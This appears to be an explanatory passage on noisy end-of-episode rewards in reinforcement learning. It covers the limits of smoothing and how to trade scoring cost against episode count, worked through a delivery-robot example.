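How well smoothing works for a hand-written score at the end of an episode depends on the network's input. Suppose the network receives only the final state, which shows the parcel's condition and the delivery time. If 25 earlier runs ended the same way, averaging their scores reduces a typical error from 0.1 to 0.02. But if the rule also subtracts 0.2 for bumping into the same door twice, which the final state doesn't show, the network spreads this penalty over all the runs that ended the same way, and the smoothed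 score doesn't discourage the robot from bumping into the door. A model that reads the whole episode, as in some forms of return decomposition, can preserve the penalty.

### Better scores or more episodes

Instead of correcting noisy scores, an operator can pay for more accurate ones. Let $c$ be the cost of scoring one episode and $\sigma^2(c)$ the noise variance at that price. A budget $B$ pays for $K = B/c$ episodes, so the noise that remains after averaging is proportional to

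$$\frac{\sigma^2(c)}{K} = \frac{c\,\sigma^2(c)}{B}$$

This is why the best price in Timor and colleagues' analysis minimizes $c\,\sigma^2(c)$ (Corollary 2). They work through three cases.

In the first, the variance follows a power law, $\sigma^2(c) = A c^{-p}$. If $p$ is above 1, doubling the price more than halves the variance, so the operator should buy the most accurate scores available. If $p$ is below 1, the cheapest scores are best. If $p$ is exactly 1, as when independent ratings each have a fixed fee, the price makes no difference.

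In the second case, the variance falls linearly from $\sigma_0^2$ to zero at a price $c_{\max}$. Suppose $\sigma_0^2$ is 0.04 and a perfect score costs \$10. The product $c\,\sigma^2(c)$ is then 0.036 at \$1, 0.1 at \$5, 0.036 at \$9 and zero at \$10. The operator should pay either the full price or almost nothing, because the product is largest at \$5.

In the third case, paying more can't remove all of the error, so $\sigma^2(c) = \sigma_{\text{floor}}^2 + A/c$. The product is $\sigma_{\text{floor}}^2\,c + A$, which rises with the price, so the cheapest scores are best. For example, if a blurry photograph misleads every rater in the same way, the operator gains more from rating new deliveries than from extra ratings of the same photograph.

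These rules count only the cost of scoring. If each delivery also costs $d$, and the deserved scores vary between runs with variance $v$, the operator should minimize roughly $(c+d)\,(v+\sigma^2(c))$. For independent ratings, with $\sigma^2(c) = A/c$, the best price is

$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{A\,d}{v}}$$

Suppose a rating costs \$1 and has an error variance of 0.01, and a delivery costs \$8. Early in training, when $v$ is about 0.02, the operator should buy two ratings per delivery. Once the robot is consistent and $v$ has fallen to 0.0004, the operator should buy about 14.

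A similar calculation shows when to replace the camera with a human inspector who makes no mistakes. If half the deliveries are good, learning from the camera's verdicts takes about twice as many episodes as learning from exact ones. The inspector is therefore worth hiring if an inspected delivery costs less than twice as much as a photographed one. This assumes the camera's error rates are constant. If they depend on the robot's route, the inspector may be worth a much higher price.
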